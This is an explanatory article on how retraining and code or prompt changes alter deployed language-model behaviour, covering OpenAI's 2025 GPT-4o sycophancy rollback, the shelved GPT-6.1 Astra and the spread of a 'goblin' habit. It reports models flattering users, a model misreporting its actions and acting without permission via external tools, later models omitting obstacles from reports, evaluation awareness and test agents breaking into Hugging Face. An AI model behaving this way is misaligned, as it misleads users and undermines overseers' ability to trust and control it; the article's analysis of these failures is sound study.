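# Retraining a Deployed AI Model and Changing Its Code: What Each Does to Behaviour

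## What a deployed model is made of, and the two ways to change it

A deployed AI language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and the software and text through which people use it. The weights and the architecture (the fixed layout of the calculation) determine how the model turns an input into probabilities for the next piece of text. A company can change the model's behaviour in two ways. The first is retraining, which means any further training that changes the weights. Retraining produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and users see no difference until the company replaces the old checkpoint with it. The second is to keep the same weights and change the software, its settings, or the instructions that precede the user's text. Such a change can alter answers as soon as it goes live.

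Retraining a model and changing its code can produce results that look identical to a user. They differ in how far a change spreads beyond its target and how easily engineers can check it beforehand or undo it.

### One request, from question to answer

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its guide for programmers. A program sends a model a question about whether semicolons are optional in JavaScript, along with the instruction "Talk like a pirate."

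The first software to handle this is the harness, the product software around a model that manages its tools, conversation history and settings. The harness assembles one long text, with the pirate instruction near the top as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's text. OpenAI's programming interface uses "developer messages" for the same purpose. Below the system prompt, the harness puts the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model may call, and the question. It may also add material from storage, such as passages that a search engine has just found or a note from an earlier conversation that this user mostly writes Python. When a chatbot recalls the name of a user's dog a month later, it is usually because the software saved a line of text and put it back into the input, not because the model's weights changed.

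The next component is the serving code, which loads the weights, runs the calculation, selects the output text and routes requests to machines. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs its models on three makes of hardware and splits each model across tens of chips or more, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The serving code cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, which is called sampling. Before drawing, Anthropic discards unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, keeping only the most likely ones whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This is called top-p sampling. The serving code then adds the chosen token to the text and runs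 the calculation again to choose the next one. If the output contains a request for a web search, the harness runs the search, pastes in the results and calls the model again.

None of these steps changes the weights, so if the next program leaves out the instruction, the model will no longer answer in a pirate accent.

How faithfully a model follows its instructions depends on the weights, though. OpenAI gives developer messages priority over user messages and likens the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language. The comparison is loose because a programming language guarantees that a function runs as written, whereas a system prompt is just more input. OpenAI warns that different versions of a model within one family can respond differently to the same prompt.

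Much of what people experience as the model comes from these outer layers. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes three examples, without mentioning new weights in any of them. In late November 2026, OpenAI announced healthcare versions of several models, which pair the models with a harness for clinical questions and send their web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. A month earlier, it had added an optional setting that feeds a model reminders of the current time. It had also begun to let developers swap the tools of an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) in the middle of a session, with some of the new tools taking effect on the next call to the model.

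### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the difference exact. Suppose there are only two possible next words, A and B, and a single number *h* stands for the input, meaning everything in the assembled text. The model has two weights, 2 for A and 1 for B, and each word's score is its weight times *h*. To turn scores into probabilities, raise *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divide by the total:

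$$P(A) = \frac{e^{2h}}{e^{2h} + e^{1h}}$$

At *h* = 1 this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. At *h* = 2 it is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.39), or 0.88.

The company now retrains the model to answer B at *h* = 1. It takes one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure, which changes every weight in the direction that makes the wanted answer more likely. In a model this simple, the change to each weight is the learning rate (which sets the step size) × (wanted probability − current probability) × *h*. The wanted probability of A is 0 and its current probability is 0.73, so with a learning rate of 0.5, A's weight changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.73) × 1 = −0.37. B's weight rises by the same amount. The weights are now 1.63 for A and 1.37 for B. The difference between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.27, so A's probability at *h* = 1 falls to 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.27), which is 0.57.

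The company wanted this change, but the model uses the same weights for every input, so the training step also changes its behaviour on inputs that weren't part of that step. At *h* = 2, the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.63. At *h* = −1, the original scores were −2 for A and −1 for B, which gave B a probability of 0.73. Although the step trained the model towards B, it lowers that probability to 0.57.

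Changing the temperature, by contrast, is a change in code. The temperature is a setting, and the serving code divides all the scores by it before computing probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles them, so at *h* = 1 they become 4 and 2, and the probability of A rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The weights are still 2 and 1, and setting the temperature back to 1 restores the original probability exactly.

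| | Weights (A, B) | Temperature | P(A) at *h* = 1 | P(A) at *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| One training step towards B | 1.63, 1.37 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Temperature halved | 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The temperature also reaches every input, but in a way that anyone can work out in advance, and it has a hard limit. Dividing both scores by the same positive number never changes their order, so no temperature will make B the favourite at *h* = 1. A second training step does it, taking A down to 0.43. (Other code could be blunter. A line that deletes A from the list of candidates would guarantee B, at every input and in every sense of the word.)

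A different prompt changes only *h*. A prompt that moves *h* from 1 to 2 raises A to 0.88, the same figure that the lower temperature gave, so nobody could tell from that figure alone which change had been made. A prompt that moves *h* to −1 makes B more likely than A. Both effects last only as long as the prompt stays in the input.

Real models have billions of weights and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and training takes a great many steps, each far smaller than this one. By the time an input reaches the final scores, it has become a list of thousands of numbers, computed by earlier layers whose weights training also changes. In the toy model, a training step changes the scores for every input except zero. In the last layer of a real model, the change for another input is proportional to how much its list overlaps with the list for the input that the company trained on. The scores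 therefore change together for inputs that look alike inside the model, and hardly change for unrelated ones. This is how retraining can teach something general from a limited set of examples, but also how it can alter behaviour that nobody had in mind, because engineers don't fully know which inputs look alike inside the model and mostly find out by testing.

### How a change reaches users

New weights go from a training run to a checkpoint, then through evaluation and a staged rollout. If there is a problem, the developer can roll back, which means putting the earlier version back into service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process as of spring 2025 for GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a base model that had already learned from a large body of text. It then fine-tuned the model, which means retraining it on a smaller,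 chosen set of examples, here ideal responses written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning came next. In this step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The update resembles the one in the toy model, but uses a score instead of a right answer. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

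Teams at OpenAI tested many small adjustments to this training separately, then combined them into a single candidate. The company ran offline evaluations on the candidate (fixed test sets on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality), along with safety evaluations that could block a launch. In-house experts also spent hours talking with it, in what the company informally calls vibe checks. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The general rollout started after that test, and for the April 2025 update it took two days. Rollouts can also go by customer group. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it began with eligible paid plans and cautioned that availability might vary during the rollout, so two people could be using different models at the same time.

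Code changes follow the usual software process. An engineer edits some lines, a colleague reviews the edit, and automated tests run. A build step then translates the source into machine instructions, which for AI includes compiling it for particular chips. Anthropic relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before release, adds spot checks, and deploys first to small "canary" groups. Because it uses three makes of hardware, it has to check infrastructure changes carefully on all of them. If something goes wrong, the engineers redeploy the previous version.

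Changing a system prompt counts as changing the code, even though the prompt is written in English. OpenAI now advises developers to keep production prompts in their application code, where they can use code review, tests and their normal deployment process "to change model behavior". It also suggests feature flags, which can turn a change on for some users before others. A prompt behind a flag can go live without a new build.

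OpenAI used both methods to deal with a fault in its April 2025 update. Late on a Sunday, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. These times come from one incident at one company and would differ elsewhere. Changing a model's weights doesn't have to be slow. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its Composer model on user feedback every few hours.

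Code changes are also easier than retraining to review and undo piece by piece. A reviewer can see which lines of code changed and object to one while approving the rest. Retraining changes a vast number of weights slightly, and reviewers can only run the new checkpoint and observe its behaviour, so they find only what their tests cover. Restoring the old checkpoint removes the fault along with every improvement from the same training run. An engineer can usually remove one code change and keep the others, although lines of code can also depend on each other in ways nobody noticed.

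### Fixed versions and names that move

Programs that use a model over the internet request it by name, and the name determines whether they receive a new checkpoint. One kind of name always refers to the same version, called a snapshot, while another is updated to refer to the newest version.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that each model ID stands for one snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update. A newer version gets a new ID. Older IDs include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and have a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, that points to the most recent dated snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, IDs have had no date. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 therefore looks like one of the older aliases, but it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that it isn't fixed a common misconception.

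Google makes a weaker promise for its Gemini models, saying that those with stable names "usually don't change". A name such as gemini-flash-latest points to the newest release of that variant, which may be a preview or an experimental model. Google gives two weeks' notice by email if the switch would break things. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers tie production applications to a particular snapshot, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. It also offers chat-latest for those who prefer to follow ChatGPT, and pointed that name at a newer model on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. You can't always tell from a name whether it is tied to one snapshot or moves to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists only gpt-6-astra, with no date, under snapshots and aliases. A product name can also stay the same when the model under it changes, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant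 in May 2026 and kept the name.

A fixed model name means only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic says that the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers (programs that screen text for dangerous content) can all change under the same model ID, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a previously steady model changes unexpectedly, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had weakened both models' understanding of pictures. The models kept their names, but OpenAI told customers who send images to run their evaluations again.

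Outside developers do not control all the settings either. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or top-p threshold, so customers cannot adjust the setting that moved A from 0.73 to 0.88 in the toy model.

### Editing a line and editing a disposition

If a product's code contains the line "temperature = 0.5", a programmer can find it, understand what it controls, change the value to 1 and roughly predict the effect. The same is possible with the weights of the two-weight model, because its leaning towards A is the difference between two numbers.

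This does not work with billions of weights. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs, such as agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed. No weight is dedicated to agreeing with users, because each weight affects many outputs, and each output depends on many weights. Engineers who want less agreement therefore work indirectly. They choose examples or reward signals, run training, which determines which weights change and by how much, and then test the result. They can also use adapters or steering vectors, which alter the calculation while the model runs, leaving its main weights unchanged.

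*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that a behaviour can depend only loosely on any particular set of weights. The researchers changed a model's behaviour by writing a chosen direction into some of its weight matrices, then fine-tuned the edited model. In some conditions much of the old behaviour came back, although fine-tuning had barely reversed the edit. On average the edited weights had moved 0.4 per cent of the way back to their earlier state, and in no run more than 2 per cent. Fine-tuning did disturb the edited direction 2.9 times as much as directions picked at random, but about 93 per cent of that disturbance pointed away from the axis that would have undone the edit. An engineer who inspected only the edited direction would have found the edit almost intact, even where the behaviour it was meant to produce had faded.

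Single facts are a partial exception. Research on direct weight editing aims to change one fact stored in a model without retraining it, and the best-known approach is called locate-then-edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), crediting work by Meng and colleagues from 2022 and 2023, describes the method as identifying where in the model a fact is stored and then changing the weights there. The calculation has to balance two competing goals, storing the new fact and leaving everything else unchanged.

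In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) put the main knowledge-editing methods through demanding tests. Their example edit changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. An edited model should give the new answer when asked directly (reliability) and when the question is reworded (generalisation). It should also answer unrelated questions as before (locality) and reason from the new fact, for instance in reverse (portability).

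ROME, a well-known editing method, was tested on an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained for step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 24.75 out of 100 across the four tests after a single edit and 0.25 after a sequence of edits. ROME also damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Accuracy on mathematics problems and other general tests fell by 2.74 points after ten edits and was close to zero after a hundred. A newer method, AlphaEdit, did much better. It left the model's reasoning nearly intact after a hundred edits and averaged 24.16 on the four tests. But its portability score was under 8, which means the model could often state the new fact but seldom use it.

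Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for the collapse. At any layer, a model's internal activity is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta), and across many inputs this activity varies a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one late layer of that model the strongest direction is about a hundred million times as strong as the weakest. They measure the damage along direction *k* as

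$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where *c*~k~ is the push that an edit gives along that direction, σ~k~ is the direction's natural strength and *n* is the number of sample inputs. When *R* passes 1, the push is larger than the signal that is normally there. A push too small to matter along a strong direction can swamp a weak one, and later layers then pass the distortion on. Repeated edits add up.

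The evidence for this account is mixed. With one method, MEMIT, reliability almost always fell as the distortion grew (a rank correlation of −0.96). With another, AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results are no reason to abandon weight editing altogether. The models they tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights.

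The best-performing method in the tests left the model's weights unchanged. It stored the new facts as text, looked up the relevant ones and added them to the model's input. On the DeepSeek model, it averaged 60.19 after the same sequence of edits, and the score for unrelated questions did not change. This method slows every later request because the software has to search the stored facts and the model has to process a longer input, whereas editing the weights doesn't slow the model's answers.

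## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI put a retrained version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of two explanations OpenAI published that week, reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

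According to OpenAI's longer explanation, the company caused the flattery by retraining the model, and it edited ChatGPT's system prompt afterwards, as part of the repair. Some retellings instead say that a change to the system prompt caused the flattery. The confusion is understandable, because in its shorter explanation OpenAI mentioned only "adjustments" to the model's default personality, which could mean either kind of change.

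### How the reward changed

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each involving new training of the kind described in the previous section. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

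Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger. The shorter explanation adds that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who rates advice seconds after reading it doesn't yet know whether it was good.

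An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can do this together. A user writes that he is about to quit his job and put his savings into a shop for left-handed scissors. The model might give a candid answer, which asks how many customers live nearby, or a flattering one, which calls the plan visionary. The primary signal rates the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal rates them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward for an answer is

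$$R = a \times \text{primary} + b \times \text{thumbs}$$

where *a* and *b* are the importance that the company gives to each signal. (These are settings of the training process, separate from the model's own weights.) At the start *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. One team proposes to add the thumbs signal with *b* = 0.4. Another team's change has the side effect of halving *a*.

| | *a* | *b* | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
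|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal added | 1 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Primary signal halved | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. The flattering answer scores higher whenever *b* is more than 0.6 times *a*, so the result depends on the ratio between the two signals, and each team changed only one of them. If each team had tested its change separately and checked only which answer scored higher, neither would have seen a problem.

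Even a lead of 0.05 can have a large effect, because training acts on it repeatedly. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. As in the two-weight model, each answer's probability depends on its score. A simple form of reinforcement learning changes each score by the learning rate × the answer's probability × (its reward − the average reward). With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the probability of the flattering answer from 0.50 to 0.506, and after a hundred steps it is 0.87. Real training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which would slow or stop this drift.

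All users share the same weights, so if feedback on one kind of conversation makes the model more inclined to agree, it can become more agreeable in other kinds too. The next section describes a similar case, in which goblins appeared outside the setting that OpenAI had trained for.

OpenAI's explanation of what happened to GPT-4o is plausible, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone to know, but this is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, made a week after the event. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It gives no figures for the relative importance of the signals. It also doesn't compare the released model with one trained in the same way but without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious experiment.

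User memory, which is stored outside the model's weights, may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. A model that tends to agree with users has more to agree with when memory adds their opinions to its input.

### What the checks before release showed

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the tests that OpenAI required for a release tracked sycophancy specifically. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The gap is strange because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and people at the company had been discussing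 the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. But the people most exposed to a flattering model are well-meaning users who ask about a business plan or a quarrel with a relative, and get encouragement when they need to hear objections. OpenAI did test answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It also had tests for deception and for hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. OpenAI's explanation gives no safety results for the April update, but the model presumably passed, since the company went on to the next stage.

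That stage was the A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the training had partly rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a test that counts them is a poor check on the training because it repeats the same mistake. In the scissors example, the flattering answer would win by 0.9 to 0.4, and the fault would look like an improvement. OpenAI concludes more mildly that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

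Only the in-house experts noticed anything, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable test results against the experts' vague unease. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the affair was giving its automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the experts' judgement.

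He is right about the outcome, but the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Any update to a model's personality will seem slightly off to somebody, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. A better criticism is that OpenAI could have followed up the testers' unease with little effort. It could have written a few dozen messages containing bad plans and false beliefs, sent them to the old and new models, and counted how often each agreed. OpenAI instead gave more weight to results from tests that weren't designed to find this fault, so those results were hardly evidence against it.

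### Two repairs

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. Over the next two days the company monitored early use, internal signals and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began the 24-hour rollback on Monday 28 April.

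The prompt change reached users perhaps a day sooner than the rollback. That was useful with so many users, but the company had already taken longer than a day to discover the problem, so better detection would have saved more time than a faster repair.

The prompt change could not fully fix the problem, because the weights still favoured agreement. In the scissors example, suppose that an instruction to avoid flattery lowers the flattering answer's score by 1.5. The answer's probability then falls from 0.87 to 0.59, a large improvement but still above the 0.50 at which training began. If an engineer deletes the instruction, the probability returns to 0.87. Restoring the old weights brings it back to 0.50 without any instruction. OpenAI has not said how much flattery remained after the real prompt change, which Willison describes as a temporary fix.

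The rollback removed whichever part of the update had caused the flattery. This helped considerably on the Monday, when OpenAI had not yet worked out what had gone wrong, because an engineer can restore an old checkpoint without knowing what is wrong with the new one. The rollback also removed the rest of the update, including the changes for memory and fresher data.

The rollback did not make GPT-4o free of sycophancy. OpenAI said only that the earlier version was more balanced, and it planned to change both its training methods and its system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Only OpenAI could make either change for all users. Individual users could write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, which work like a system prompt but affect only their own conversations.

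### A model that OpenAI held back

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as formal reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

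The clearest test of the promise to block launches came almost seventeen months later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

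*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests had found GPT-6.1 Astra worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

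The same model had become less prone to stopping before a task is done, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. If training gives more credit for finished tasks, a model that never stops to ask will tend to score well, unless another signal penalises it for overstepping. Jain said OpenAI still had to look for the root cause, so it is unknown whether this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

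To fix the problem, OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

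In both cases, retraining produced weights with an unwanted disposition. In April 2025, OpenAI served those weights to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and needed an emergency prompt and a day-long rollback to remove them from service. The public never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so there was nothing to roll back. The delay affected OpenAI and customers waiting for a more capable model.

A model can harm outsiders even before its public release, however. OpenAI's employees use models for practical work before release, and in July 2026 agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has since tightened its process. A model now needs one safety review before internal use and another before release. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training,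 and has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the spring of 2025, the checks that OpenAI described came after it had a candidate for launch.

OpenAI kept its promise in this instance. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, over deception, which in 2025 it had mostly tracked without letting the results stop a launch. But Astra was an easier case than the flattering GPT-4o. By these accounts, Astra did badly on tests that measured the fault, so nobody had to trust an expert's impression over good numbers. An agent that oversteps its permissions is also closer to an ordinary security risk than a flattering chatbot is. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in and several related incidents, which may explain its caution better than its May 2025 commitment does. The Astra case doesn't show whether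 OpenAI would keep the harder promise, to stop a launch when users like the model and only the testers are uneasy.

There is some evidence on OpenAI's smaller promises. When it updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. In April 2025, it had published only thin release notes for an update that changed the personality of its main product.

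Even when a fault is formal grounds for blocking a launch, the company must still decide how serious it has to be. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings on the two models it released in November. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI knew of this weakness and disclosed it, but released the models anyway. The weakness is close to the honesty fault that contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been milder, since OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra.

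OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them checked for it. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass even a test designed to catch the problem.

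## OpenAI's goblins: a habit that spread beyond the setting it was trained in

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days, but it took months to trace a smaller fault in its later models. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

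OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, an optional personality in ChatGPT. Choosing it added a system prompt that called the model "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. The prompt applied only when a user chose Nerdy. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward signal for the Nerdy style, and that training changed weights that all users share.

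### What OpenAI counted

In November, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It's hard to judge whether it should have, because the company doesn't give the starting rates, and a word that rose by 175 per cent from 4 answers in a million to 11 would still be rare.

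The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. OpenAI argues that the word would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked it up from an internet trend.

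These shares can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training, since a request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins. So OpenAI examined its reward signals. It used Codex to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with others from the same task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to those that mentioned the creatures.

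OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the answers with "goblin" scored. It also doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, since those answers are probably more playful in other ways too. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" and scoring the same answer again. The cause hardly matters for the training, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

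To investigate the goblins outside Nerdy, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. If training doubled both rates in the example above, mentions would rise from 100 to 200 for Nerdy users and from 50 to 100 for users who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

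The proportions might match because the Nerdy setting and the ordinary one rely on many of the same weights. In the two-weight model, suppose that training raises the score for "goblin" by 0.69 in every setting. Since *e*^0.69 is about 2, the odds of the word double everywhere. For a rare word, this roughly doubles the probability, whether it started at one in 25 or one in 1,950. OpenAI doesn't go into this much detail, and real training would not raise the score so evenly.

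### How a new model can inherit a habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so goblins appear more often in the responses the model writes during training, which researchers call rollouts.
4. OpenAI reuses some rollouts as examples for fine-tuning.
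5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins, and its answers can supply the next set of examples.

The fourth step matters most for later models. A company can stop using the old weights and still pass on the old model's habits, because that model wrote part of the new one's training data. If the examples that mention goblins no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the new model also learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

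OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were used in the same way, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses left out.

OpenAI measured the word counts, the scores from the reward signal, the parallel rise during training and the presence of creatures in the data. It inferred that these were causally linked, writing that "the evidence suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, or one on the same data with the goblins removed. Either would show how much the reward and the reused examples each contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found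 the cause, and the company doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward, so the goblins in GPT-5.5 may have come from the reused examples, the reward, or both.

Even so, this diagnosis is better supported than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI saw the habit grow during training in a setting where it had not rewarded the habit.

### When a habit stays where it was learned

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a habit trained under one system prompt does not always spread to others. They reproduced the goblin habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first had a model write thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, including a reply to a question about the time in Perth that brought up "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then fine-tuned separate copies of the small models on these answers, each under a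 different system prompt, and counted how often goblins appeared under that prompt and under others. They used the difference between the two rates to measure how narrowly the habit generalises.

When Llama learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others. When it learned the habit under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt.

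Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They argue that training under a prompt close to this persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distant role mainly changes behaviour in that role. To measure a prompt's distance from the default, they averaged each model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts, once with the prompt and once with no system prompt, and compared the two averages. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, greater distance correlated with narrower spread (0.72 on average for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). They caution that distance only helps to rank prompts and can't predict how far a given habit will spread.

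By this account, the goblin habit in OpenAI's model should have stayed confined to the Nerdy personality. A further experiment suggests a possible explanation for why it spread. The researchers trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under a specific prompt, and compared the result with that of each step alone. The figures are the percentage of answers that mention goblins.

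| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Much of the 68.0 per cent comes directly from the first round of training. But the second round added more than 20 points under prompts it didn't include, where on its own it had produced almost nothing. So new training on a habit spreads much more widely in a model that already has the habit in ordinary use. OpenAI's models may have been in this position, since GPT-5.1 already used the word more and reused rollouts could have reinforced it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Zhao and colleagues used tiny models and examples that all contained goblins, while OpenAI applied a mild preference to far larger models through reinforcement learning.

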